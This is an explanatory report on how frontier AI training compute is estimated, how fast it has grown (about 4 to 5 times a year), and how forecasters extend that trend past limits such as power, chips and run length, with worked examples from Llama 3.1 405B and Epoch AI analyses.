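# How forecasts of frontier AI training compute deal with hardware limits

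## What is training compute, and what is it made of?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. The similar-looking unit FLOP/s measures a machine's speed in floating-point operations per second. Training compute totals for the largest models have 26 digits. Meta's language model Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

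A language model consists mostly of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a computer multiplies its input by. During training, the model receives text split into small fragments called tokens and predicts each next token. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens. Using a larger model or more text tends to give better results and requires more operations, so training compute is a rough measure of a project's size. A frontier training run is one of the largest of its time by this measure.

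### Two ways of estimating it

Some developers publish the figure. For the others, analysts work it out from the design of the model or from the machines that trained it, and Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* is a guide to both methods. (Epoch AI is a research institute that keeps public databases of AI models, chips and data centres.)

Take the model first. In a dense model, one that uses all its parameters on every token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition as a token passes through. That makes two operations. The algorithm then works backwards through the layers to find the corrections. For each layer it calculates how the error depends on the layer's weights, and also how it depends on the layer's input, and each calculation costs about as much as the forward pass did. The backward pass therefore adds four operations per parameter,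 for a total of six:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

If the developer trains on the same data twice, the tokens count twice. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only part of their parameters. For these models, Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation of its model database, prescribes counting only the parameters used for each token.

Meta's engineers described their run in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The model is dense, with 405 billion parameters, and they trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

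6 × 405 × 10⁹ × 15.6 × 10¹² ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta reported the same number. The rule also fits older models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists OpenAI's GPT-3 at 175 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens and 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, and the rule gives 3.15 × 10²³. The developers may have used the same rule to get their figures, so these matches are limited evidence that it is accurate. The rule also gives a slightly low figure for Meta's model. Nvidia, which makes the chips that Meta used, puts the work for one sequence of text at 2.17 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. With 8,192 tokens to a sequence, that comes to 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP over the whole training text. Nearly all of the difference comes from attention, the part of the model that compares each token with the others in its passage. Attention takes more computation per token as the passage gets longer, and the parameter count doesn't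 reflect that.

The hardware provides a more independent check:

training compute ≈ number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × time

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that the run achieves. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta trained on up to 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips and got about 400 trillion FLOP/s from each. An H100's peak is 989 trillion FLOP/s at the precision Meta used, so utilization was about 41%.

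The time needs more care. Meta's engineers wrote about a 54-day period of the run, but they were analysing breakdowns and chose those days as a snapshot. At the speeds above, 54 days would yield only 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth too little. Epoch AI, in a study of whether AI training can keep growing until 2030, put the run at 72 days. The best public figure comes from Meta's model card, the fact sheet that accompanied the release. Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, a catalogue page, reproduces it: 30.84 million GPU-hours, which on 16,384 chips would be 78 days. GPU-hours already combine the number of chips with the time, so they can go straight into the formula:

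30.84 × 10⁶ hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.41 ≈ 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta reported that useful training filled a little over 90% of the elapsed time. Reducing the GPU-hours by a tenth to account for this gives 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is within 10% of the result from the six-times rule and almost the same as the total from Nvidia's fuller count. The estimate is still imprecise because utilization ranged from 38% to 43% over the stages of the run and the GPU-hours may include work done after the main training.

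Outsiders rarely have such good inputs. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as the typical utilization of large runs, and an analyst guessing within that range can be off by more than half. For this reason, Epoch AI prefers to count operations when the parameters and tokens are public. When neither method works, its analysts use benchmark scores. They fit a curve of score against compute for models whose compute they know, then use it to estimate the compute of a model from its score. They also label each estimate by confidence. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, "likely" a factor of 10 and "speculative" a factor of about 31. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4 is speculative because it depends on second-hand reports of the model's hardware and training duration. Developers have published little about their largest runs since 2025, so many of the newest points on a chart of training compute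 are estimates of this sort.

### The machines

An accelerator is a chip built to multiply matrices, the large grids of numbers used in AI. Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs are the best-known kinds. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory chips, sits next to the processor and supplies it with data quickly. Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM and draws up to 700 watts. At the speed Meta achieved, one H100 would have needed about 3,000 years to train Llama 3.1 405B. It also could not have held the model, because the parameters alone take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, which is more than ten H100s can hold.

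Developers join accelerators into a cluster, which works on a training run as one machine. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes a Meta cluster in one building with eight H100s per server, two servers per rack, 192 racks per pod and eight pods. That made about 24,000 chips, of which the Llama 3 training run used up to 16,384. Each chip processes its share of a batch (the training data used for one update of the weights), and all the chips must combine their results before the next batch can begin. One broken chip can therefore force the entire job to restart. Over 54 days of training, Meta logged 466 interruptions, 419 of them unplanned, and traced about 78% of the unplanned ones to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Software handled nearly all the recoveries, and people had to intervene significantly only three times.

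The interconnect is the set of links that carry data between chips, servers or data centres. If the links are too slow, chips stand idle and utilization drops. Chips in the same Meta server communicated over NVLink, Nvidia's short-range connection, and chips in different servers communicated over a network running at 400 gigabits per second. Meta's engineers arranged the work so that the chips exchanging the most data were in the same server and as little data as possible crossed between pods, where bandwidth was lowest. When they doubled the number of chips from 8,192 to 16,384 and kept the batch the same size, utilization fell from 43% to 41%, which they attributed to each group of chips receiving a smaller share of the batch.

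Numerical precision is the number of bits used to store each number. Using fewer bits makes rounding coarser but lets a chip do more operations per second. Nvidia rates the H100 at 989 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion with 8-bit ones. Meta trained in a 16-bit format but added up the corrections in 32-bit, since rounding errors accumulate in long sums. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) notes that AI training moved from 32-bit to 16-bit and partly to 8-bit numbers between 2019 and 2025. This complicates comparisons over time, because an operation counts as one FLOP whatever its precision, and Epoch AI makes no adjustment for it. A developer who switches from 16 to 8 bits can nearly double the training compute of a run on the same chips in the same time, but the model will not necessarily learn twice as much. In hardware estimates, an analyst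 who enters the 8-bit peak for a 16-bit run gets twice the true figure.

### What counts as training

Meta's figure of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict text. It excludes post-training, the later stage that turned the model into an assistant. Meta ran six rounds of post-training. For each prompt, the engineers typically had the latest version of the model write 10 to 30 answers, and a second model picked the best one for further training.

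Reinforcement learning raises the same problem. The model makes many attempts at a task, and the training algorithm makes it more likely to repeat what scored well. Generating the attempts takes only forward passes, at about two operations per parameter per token, so the factor of six does not apply to that part. Including reinforcement learning in the count can change which of two runs is larger. Suppose one developer uses 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP on pre-training and almost nothing afterwards, while another uses 4 × 10²⁵ on pre-training and 3 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning. Counting only pre-training makes the first run larger, even though the second used more compute in total.

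Organisations differ in what they count as training compute. Epoch AI's total includes pre-training and the compute used to train any existing model that the developer built on, while fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) goes in a separate column. Epoch AI excluded fine-tuned versions of existing models from an analysis of the frontier trend because they are less informative about how pre-training has grown. European law includes more in the total. Providers have to count fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training text written by another model), according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, a trade-press summary. An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes two ways to estimate compute, one based on hardware and the other on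 the model's architecture.

Whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic data is disputed. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, asks regulators to exclude it because a developer is unlikely to use all of a generated dataset in the final training mix. That is a fair accounting point, but excluding synthetic data leaves out compute that was actually used. So does ignoring distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* gives the example of DistilBERT, a compressed version of the language model BERT that kept 97% of BERT's capabilities and took only 3% as much compute to train. Counting only that 3% omits the compute used to train BERT, without which DistilBERT could not exist. Meta likewise used its 405-billion-parameter model to improve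 the smaller Llama models. The broader count is more useful for forecasting hardware needs, since generating data occupies accelerators just as pre-training does. The published record, however, is mostly about pre-training.

### One run and the whole stock

One training run uses a small part of a company's compute. The same accelerators also serve users (inference) and run experiments, including the many small trial runs that precede a large one. Because chips differ in speed, analysts express large collections of them in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database calculates these by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, so one Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. The unit is based on chip specifications, so two chips with the same rating can perform differently in a real run.

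The compute used in a training run is easy to confuse with the stock of computing power and with chip shipments. The stock is all the computing power that exists at one moment, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Shipments add to that stock. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, delivered 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026. A training run uses part of the stock for weeks or months, as Meta's did with its 16,384 H100s. The compute a company uses can also differ from the compute it owns, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) separates the two. A rising stock therefore makes larger runs possible, but a company may use the increase to serve customers.

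### Growth factors, limits and workarounds

Forecasters usually state growth as a yearly factor. Training compute that grows fourfold a year, roughly the pace that Epoch AI found, rises 16-fold in two years and 64-fold in three. The time it takes to double follows from the factor *g*:

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln *g*

Compute that grows by a factor of 4 a year doubles every six months. Small differences in the annual factor compound quickly. Over five years, compute grows about 1,000-fold at a factor of 4 a year and about 3,100-fold at a factor of 5.

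Pilz and colleagues found that the number of chips in the leading AI supercomputers grew by a factor of 1.6 a year, and so did the performance of each chip. Multiplying the two gives growth in combined performance of about 2.5 times a year, or a doubling every nine months. If the number of chips stopped growing and nothing else changed, combined performance would grow by only 1.6 times a year and take about 18 months to double. The hardware formula is also a product, of chips, peak speed, utilization and time, so multiplying the growth factors of those four gives the growth factor of training compute.

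A hardware limit is a physical or supply constraint that would slow the growth of training compute if nothing else changed. A workaround is an engineering change that lets training compute keep growing while the limit still holds. For example, the local electricity supply can cap the number of accelerators that one site can run. A developer may respond by spreading a training run over several sites. Each site still draws no more power than before, but the run now depends on the interconnect between the sites.

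## How fast has training compute grown, and what drove the growth?

The training compute of the largest AI models has recently grown by a factor of about 4 to 5 a year. This estimate comes from databases of published models, so it depends on which models and years analysts include. The growth came from more chips, faster chips and longer training runs.

### The trend in training runs

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected 123 "milestone" systems published between 1952 and 2022. To qualify, a system had to learn from data, come with experimental results, advance the state of the art and be notable, for example for its historical importance or for having more than 1,000 citations. Systems from 2020 onwards were too recent for such tests, so the researchers chose those by judgement. They counted only the compute used in each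 model's final training run.

The growth estimates come from straight lines fitted to a plot of the logarithm of training compute against publication date. Steady exponential growth is a straight line on such a plot, and the slope gives the yearly growth factor. The uncertainty in the slope was estimated by repeating the fit 1,000 times, each time redrawing the sample of models at random and multiplying each compute estimate by a random number between ½ and 2. The middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval.

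The fits suggested three eras. Before 2010, training compute doubled about every 21 months, close to the pace of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years. From 2010, as deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) spread, compute doubled every 5.6 months, or grew by a factor of 4.4 a year, with an interval of 3.8 to 5.3. In late 2015 a group of far larger models appeared, beginning with DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, and compute within this group doubled about every 10 months.

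Starting the deep learning era in 2012 instead of 2010 changes its doubling time only from 5.6 to 5.7 months. The end date matters much more. From September 2012 to December 2017, the doubling time in the same database is 3.7 months, close to the 3.4 months OpenAI published in 2018. The trend for the very large models is the least certain of the three. Sevilla and colleagues picked out those models by eye, then set a numerical threshold to match, and had only 16 models to fit. Lower thresholds lengthened the doubling time to as much as 11.6 months.

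Epoch AI repeated the analysis in 2024 with 333 notable models published since 2010, up from 98 in the earlier study. Training compute across these models grew by a factor of 4.1 per year, with a 90% interval of 3.7 to 4.6. Epoch AI used a simpler rule to define the frontier, counting every model that ranked among the ten largest by training compute at its release. Frontier compute grew by a factor of 5.3 per year between 2010 and May 2024. Using the top five or the top twenty instead hardly changes this rate.

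A single straight line fits the frontier poorly, however, because growth slowed around 2018. The estimated growth rate since then depends on whether the fitted line can only change slope at the slowdown or can also jump to a new level. It also depends on whether the data include AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, later versions of DeepMind's program that used far more compute than other models of their time.

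| Growth a year since about 2018 | Line bends | Line bends and jumps |
|---|---|---|
| Without the two AlphaGo models | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| With them | 3.3 | 4.4 |

Epoch AI prefers an estimate of 4.2 times a year, with an interval of 3.6 to 4.9. It left out the AlphaGo models because most of their compute went into simulating games to generate data. That reason is weaker now that language models also generate training data during reinforcement learning. The choice greatly affects a forecast, because over five years compute grows about 390-fold at 3.3 times a year and about 2,500-fold at 4.8.

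Epoch AI tentatively attributes the slowdown in growth to hardware limits. It suggests that early deep learning experiments were small compared with the hardware already available, so developers could scale them up quickly, but that beyond about 10²² FLOP they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips.

The measured growth rate for language models can depend heavily on the start date. The training compute of notable language models grew by 9.5 times a year from June 2017 to May 2024, but much of that growth was catching up, because they started well below the largest systems in other fields. They reached the frontier around the release of GPT-3 in mid-2020. From then on, the training compute of the ten largest language models grew by 5.0 times a year, with a wide interval of 3.1 to 7.3. Epoch AI's overview currently gives a similar figure for frontier language models since 2020, roughly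 5 times a year with a 90% interval of 4 to 6, but it doesn't explain how the models were selected or how the trend was fitted.

To check its estimate that training compute grew 4 to 5 times a year, Epoch AI projected forward from GPT-3. The projection gives 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2 × 10²⁵. GPT-4 was among the models used to calculate the growth rate, so this is not an independent test. A forecaster in 2020 would have had only the earlier data, which gave growth of 3.2 times a year for notable models and 6.9 for the frontier. Projecting from GPT-3 at those rates gives 8 × 10²⁴ to 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4. That range includes Epoch AI's estimate, but its upper end is more than eight times its lower end after less than three years of growth.

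### The growth of the machines

Pilz and colleagues studied the clusters themselves, using a dataset of 501 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025. They defined an AI supercomputer as a system of AI chips on one campus that, when it began operating, had at least 1% of the performance of the largest such system. They ran Google searches for successive 12-day periods, had a language model extract names and chip counts from the results, and checked each candidate by hand. Many entries came from company announcements and the Top500, a ranking of supercomputers. The team calculated growth rates from 57 of the systems, each among the ten fastest in the world when it began operating.

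The researchers estimate that their dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. It includes about 43% of Meta's chips, less than 4% of Google's TPUs and nothing from Apple. Low coverage need not distort the growth rate if the missing systems grew as fast as the recorded ones. But if a company stops announcing its largest machines, the measured growth of the largest systems will be too low.

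| | Summit, January 2019 | Colossus, March 2025 | Growth a year among leading systems (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit performance | 3.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 2.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 2.5 (2.4–2.7) |
| Number of chips | 28,000 | 200,000 | 1.6 (1.5–1.8) |
| Performance per chip | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 1.6 (1.5–1.7) |
| Power | 13 MW | 300 MW | 2.0 (1.8–2.2) |
| Hardware cost (2025 dollars) | $200 million | $7 billion | 1.9 (1.8–2.1) |
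| Performance per watt | 2.7 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s | 6.6 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s | 1.34 (1.25–1.43) |

Performance grew about 1.9 times a year between Summit, a scientific machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, and Colossus, which belongs to Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. That is well below the fitted 2.5. Pilz and colleagues left Summit out of the fit because it started up before 2019. They noted that several machines from 2017 and 2018 lie far above their trend line, and that scientists used those early systems mainly for research, not for large training runs. Leaving them out makes sense if the aim is to explain the growth of AI training, but it makes growth look faster.

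Chips in the leading systems improved by 1.6 times a year, while AI chips in general improved by about 1.4 times a year at 16-bit precision. Owners of leading systems buy the newest chips, and in this period most moved from Nvidia's V100 to the A100 and then the H100.

The power figures add little independent evidence. Owners reported power for only 15% of the systems. For the rest, Pilz and colleagues multiplied each chip's rated power by the number of chips and added standard allowances for other equipment and cooling. Dividing growth in performance by growth in performance per watt (2.5 ÷ 1.34) therefore almost automatically gives a figure close to the growth in power.

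Higher spending accounts for most of the growth in performance. Hardware cost grew by a factor of 1.9 a year and performance per dollar by a factor of 1.36. On a logarithmic scale, where growth factors add, higher spending contributed about two-thirds of the growth and cheaper computation about one-third. The cost figures are rough; Pilz and colleagues estimate that most are within a factor of three of the true value. Higher spending was also the main cause of the longer trend in notable models since 2010, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*.

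The cost of training grew faster than the cost of the machines. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated that training costs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. Pilz and colleagues give two reasons why this is higher than the factor of 1.9 for machine costs. Longer runs occupy a cluster for more of its useful life, so more of the purchase price counts towards each run, and spending on research staff has increased.

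### Do the parts add up?

The largest runs also grew longer, by about 1.4 times a year. Multiplying this by the growth in performance gives

2.5 × 1.4 = 3.5

which is less than the 4 to 5 in the record of training runs. Over five years, that gap compounds to a factor of two to six.

Pilz and colleagues explain it by changing two of their inputs. First, they drop machines owned by governments and universities. Companies carried out the vast majority of AI training runs, and their leading machines grew by 2.7 times a year, compared with 1.9 for public ones. The product rises to 3.8. They then measure each machine at the fastest precision its chips support, whether 32, 16 or 8 bits, because the record of training runs makes no adjustment for precision. Company machines grew by 3.0 times a year on this measure, and

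3.0 × 1.4 = 4.2

which is exactly Epoch AI's preferred figure for the frontier since 2018.

Excluding public machines is easy to justify, but the change of precision is more doubtful because it assumes that developers used 8-bit numbers as soon as their chips supported them. Pilz and colleagues say they do not know when 8-bit training became widespread, and Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B in a 16-bit format on chips that also supported 8-bit. Without the precision adjustment the product is 3.8, so the exact match with 4.2 is partly luck, although 3.8 is still within the uncertainty around 4.2.

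Longer runs and faster machines also don't fully explain the current growth figure for language models, 5 times a year. Run length grew by 1.4 times a year, so machine performance would have had to grow by 3.6 times a year, which is above the top of the interval for company machines (3.3). The remaining growth could have come from runs using a larger share of the available hardware. Pilz and colleagues divided the compute of the largest runs by their length, assumed 40% utilization, and found that the performance needed grew by 3.4 times a year, which was not statistically significantly different from 3.0. The leading company machines had about ten times the performance that the largest runs needed, so runs could have grown faster than the machines for some time.

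A separate calculation by Epoch AI points to a simpler cause. Its analysts took the largest models since 2018 and estimated the growth in each part directly from the training runs:

| Part | Growth a year | 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69 | 1.50–1.91 |
| Length of run | 1.53 | 1.37–1.71 |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41 | 1.36–1.48 |

These three multiply to 3.6, again short of the measured 4.2. Here the shortfall comes from missing data. Developers disclose different details about different models, so each growth rate is based on a different set of models. When Epoch AI used only the models for which it knew all three parts, the product was 4.27 times a year, which agrees well with the total. Utilization may have added a factor of about 1.1 a year, but Epoch AI left it out because it had estimates for only 22 models.

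Changes in ownership and precision could therefore plausibly explain the gap, but incomplete records could produce one of the same size. Both analyses broadly agree that more chips contributed the most to the growth in training compute, and that longer runs contributed about a third of the growth since 2018.

### Why runs may stop getting longer

Longer training runs cannot keep adding a third of the growth indefinitely. Epoch AI found that training duration grew by a factor of 1.4 a year (90% interval 1.3 to 1.5), based on 38 language models released after 2020, each among the five largest when it was published. According to Pilz and colleagues, the largest runs of 2030 might last 16 months if that trend continued.

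A developer would have reason to stop well before that. Suppose a company has fixed its budget and the date on which training must end, and has only to choose when to begin. Starting earlier gives more time to compute. Starting later means less time, but the same money buys better chips, and better algorithms get more from each operation. If the run keeps the chips and methods it started with, its value is proportional to

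*L* × e^(−*gL*)

where *L* is the length of the run in years and *g* is the combined rate of progress in hardware and algorithms. This expression is largest when *L* = 1/*g*. Epoch AI's central estimates are that algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year and hardware performance per dollar by 1.35. Then

*g* = ln(3 × 1.35) ≈ 1.40, and 1/*g* ≈ 0.71 years, or about 8.6 months

A developer planning a 16-month run would lose 6% of the computing time by waiting a month to start, but would gain about 12% in efficiency, so waiting is worthwhile. With a four-month run, the developer would lose 25% of the time for the same 12% gain, so it is better to start at once.

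Epoch AI estimates that the longest worthwhile training run is between 6.1 and 14.2 months. Most of that uncertainty comes from the pace of algorithmic progress, which could be anywhere from 2x to 6x a year. If the current trend continues, the largest runs will reach that length in May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

The calculation assumes that developers cannot upgrade a run once it has begun, which is only partly true. Epoch AI thinks developers can add newly acquired chips partway through, so it left growing budgets out of the calculation. If hardware upgrades during a run became easy, only algorithmic progress would favour a later start, and the best length would rise to about 11 months. It would be longer still if developers could adopt new algorithms midway. Runs longer than nine months are therefore better seen as poor value than as impossible.

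If training runs stop getting longer and the computing power of clusters keeps growing at the same rate, training compute would grow by a factor of 3.0 a year instead of 4.2, and its doubling time would lengthen from about 5.8 months to 7.6. To maintain growth of 4.2 times a year, developers would have to expand their clusters faster or spread each run over several clusters.

### The record since 2025

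In February 2025 xAI released Grok 3, the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP in training. Grok 4 followed in July, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. All 200,000 chips of Colossus would take about 73 days to do that much computation at 16-bit precision and 40% utilization. From GPT-3 in 2020 to Grok 4, estimated training compute grew by a factor of about 4.3 a year, which is within the range of the earlier estimates.

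Grok 4 was still the largest known training run in Epoch AI's overview in September 2026, more than a year after its release. None of the ten analyses listed in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* from mid-September to mid-November 2026 is about the size of a training run. Developers released many stronger models in that time, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but no public estimate shows that any of them took more compute to train than Grok 4.

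Growth may really have paused for a while. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, disappointed many users and added to doubts inside AI companies about building ever larger models, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, and GPT-5 was probably a smaller training run. But secrecy alone could also make growth appear to pause. A database of published models omits any that a company never reveals, and it lags behind training because models are released some time after their runs end. Many known models also lack a compute figure. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts 70 notable models from 2023 with their own training run, and only 44 of them have a compute figure.

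When developers don't disclose how they trained a model, analysts must infer its training compute from indirect evidence. Epoch AI estimated the compute for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus from its benchmark scores. The estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, is based on a remark that training had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. The estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Claude Opus 4 is extrapolated upwards from a guess about an older, smaller model. Epoch AI gives it the lowest confidence label, speculative, so the true figure could lie anywhere from 5 × 10²⁴ to 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is a thousandfold range, and compute growing 4.2 times a year takes almost five years to grow that much, so analysts cannot use estimates this uncertain to tell whether the trend continued or stopped in 2026.

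Benchmark scores can also lead analysts to overestimate training compute. This happens when a developer finds a way to get better results from the same compute and the analyst still relies on the old relation between scores and compute.

In September 2026, Epoch AI began publishing estimates of how much computing power five leading developers use (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). The estimates combine research, training and inference, so they give only an upper limit on the size of a developer's largest training run.

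If growth had continued at 4 to 5 times a year after Grok 4, the largest run would have reached roughly 3 to 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by November 2026. Epoch AI puts Amazon and Anthropic's New Carlisle site at 700,000 H100-equivalents. A data centre of that size could perform that much computation in four to five and a half months at 16-bit precision and 40% utilization. Existing hardware could therefore have supported such a run, but no developer has disclosed one.

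## How do forecasters carry the trend past a known hardware limit?

Forecasters who expect training compute to keep growing by a factor of 4 to 5 a year must account for years in which power, chips or some other input may run short. They use four main methods, which differ most in how they treat workarounds that nobody has found yet.

| Method | What the forecaster extends | How workarounds enter |
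|---|---|---|
| Trend line | Total training compute | New ones arrive about as often as in the past |
| Decomposition | Each factor separately, such as chips and run length | One factor may stop growing, and the forecaster decides whether others make up for it |
| Ceiling model | The supply of each input that could run short | The forecaster lists them one by one |
| Supply model | Planned factories, sites and budgets | Companies have already begun to build them |

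### Extending the total

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, defends extending the trend line as the default method. The forecaster measures recent growth, examines its causes and assumes it will continue unless there is an obvious reason it cannot. Epoch AI projects that the largest models of 2030 will use about 1,000 times as much training compute as those at the time of writing. Growth of 4 to 5 times a year would produce that increase in between four and five years. Epoch AI considers the most credible reasons for a departure from the trend to be a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, a shortage of chips or energy, and the automation of much AI research.

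Trend lines are useful because the forecaster does not have to know which workaround will come next. Someone who extended the total in 2019, for example, did not need to predict the move to 8-bit numbers, as long as something of similar value arrived. But a forecaster who extends a fitted line assumes that every past gain can be repeated. If part of the growth came from a change that can happen only once, the forecast still includes that part in every future year.

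### Letting one factor stop

A decomposition brings such gains into view, because the forecaster gives each factor in the hardware formula its own growth rate and its own stopping point. Run length is the clearest candidate for stopping, since runs longer than about nine months are poor value. Suppose that training compute grows by a factor of 5 a year and that longer runs supply 1.4 of it. Once runs stop getting longer, growth falls to

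5 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 3.6 times a year

The doubling time lengthens from 5.2 months to 6.5, so compute grows about 160-fold over four years instead of 625-fold. A forecaster who had extended the trend in total compute would predict nearly four times too much, even though every other factor had continued on its earlier trend.

The date when training runs stop getting longer is also uncertain. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) argued in *The longest training run* that runs were likely to stay below 14 to 15 months. At the measured rate, runs take about 1.4 years to lengthen from 9 months to 14.5, so using the older limit moves the slowdown from spring 2027 to autumn 2028.

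Developers may also react to the limit by training on more chips, as Epoch AI points out. In its breakdown of the largest runs, the number of chips grew by 1.69 times a year, and that rate would have to rise to about 2.4 to replace the contribution of longer runs. The main judgement in any decomposition is whether it would. The factors' past growth rates reflect the choices of the same few companies, and a company that cannot usefully train for longer has more reason to buy chips. Holding the other factors at their old rates assumes no such reaction, which in this example gives total growth of 3.6 times a year. Extending the total assumes that extra chips make up the whole loss, which gives 5 times a year. A partial reaction would give something in between.

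The breakdown seems fairly stable. Epoch AI repeated it for the five, ten and fifteen largest models at each date and found no statistically significant differences in the growth rates. The share of growth from chip numbers changed the most. It accounted for 48% among the top five and 40% among the top ten. If that difference is real, the very largest runs depend most on adding chips, which shortages of power and chips would affect directly.

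### Estimating a ceiling for each limit

A ceiling is a forecaster's estimate of the largest training run that a given limit allows by a given date. The most detailed public example is in Epoch AI's August 2024 report, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* Epoch AI set its target by extending the trend from Llama 3.1 405B for six years at 4.1 times a year, which gives about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030. It then asked whether the inputs for such a run could exist by then.

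"Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?" examines four constraints, three of which concern hardware. One of the three is the latency wall, the largest training run that can finish in the available time when its sequential steps can't go any faster.

| Constraint | Largest run possible by 2030, in FLOP (80% range) |
|---|---|
| Electric power in the United States | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
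| Latency wall | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The analysts estimated that the fourth constraint, training data, would allow runs of between 6 × 10²⁸ and 2 × 10³² FLOP. Given all four constraints, they concluded that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP was likely to be feasible by the end of the decade. That is 10,000 times the estimate for GPT-4 and matches the trend-line target. Among the hardware limits, they expected power to restrict training first and chip production second, with the latency wall a distant third. They did not try to settle whether any company would pay for a suitable cluster, which would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

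The ranges come from a simulation. For each uncertain input, such as the growth of power capacity or the length of a run, the analysts guessed a low, a middle and a high value (the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles) and fitted a probability distribution to the three. The simulation draws values for the inputs and works out the largest run that each constraint would allow. Workarounds enter at particular places in the calculation. For power, the main one is to spread a run over several sites:

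power ceiling = the larger of (*one campus*) and (*several sites*)

where the figure for several sites is itself the smaller of two numbers, the run that their combined power would support and the run that the links between them would support.

The ceilings leave out any workaround that nobody has listed, as well as some that the analysts knew of but considered too uncertain. The analysts assumed that 4-bit training would not prove useful, and that power supply would grow no faster than utilities and independent analysts forecast, although they thought that a developer willing to pay for new power stations could get much more. These choices lower the ceilings, but others could raise them. For example, the central estimate assumes that one company holds a third of all the power capacity of American AI data centres, or of the world's stock of AI chips, and devotes 80% of its share to a single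 training run, which gives the run 26% of the total.

A training run has to fit under all the ceilings at once, so each limit that a forecaster adds lowers the combined estimate, even when developers could probably overcome any one of them. Suppose that power and chips each have an even chance of allowing a run of a given size. If the two are independent, the chance that both allow it is one in four. The effect is weaker when limits tend to ease together. Epoch AI assumed a correlation of 0.5 between growth in power capacity and growth in chip production, reasoning that heavy investment in one would come with heavy investment in the other. If the two ceilings themselves had that correlation, the chance in the example would rise to about one in three.

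The analysts called a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP feasible, and that size is exactly in the middle of the power range on a logarithmic scale. If it is also the median, the run had only about an even chance of being possible based on power alone. Calling it "likely" then makes sense only if the supply estimates are too low, as the analysts intended.

One of the other correlations looks wrong. The appendix lists +0.5 between run length and the growth of power capacity, on the grounds that developers short of power would want to train for longer. That would make the correlation negative. The entry for run length and chip production has the same problem. The error may be only in the table. But if the simulation used the positive sign, it tended to combine scarce power with short runs and ample power with long ones, which makes the published ranges too wide.

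### Where the 6 gigawatts come from

Epoch AI also worked out how much power the run on the trend line would need. Each of the 16,000 or so H100s that trained Llama 3.1 405B accounts for about 1,700 watts of capacity once servers, network and cooling are included, so the cluster needed 27 megawatts. The run of 2030 is about 5,000 times larger. With the same chips, precision and run length it would need 135 gigawatts, more than a quarter of the average power that the whole United States generated in 2023. Three expected improvements bring the figure down:

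5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 208

208 × 27 megawatts ≈ 5.6 gigawatts

Epoch AI rounds these results to 200 times the power and 6 gigawatts.

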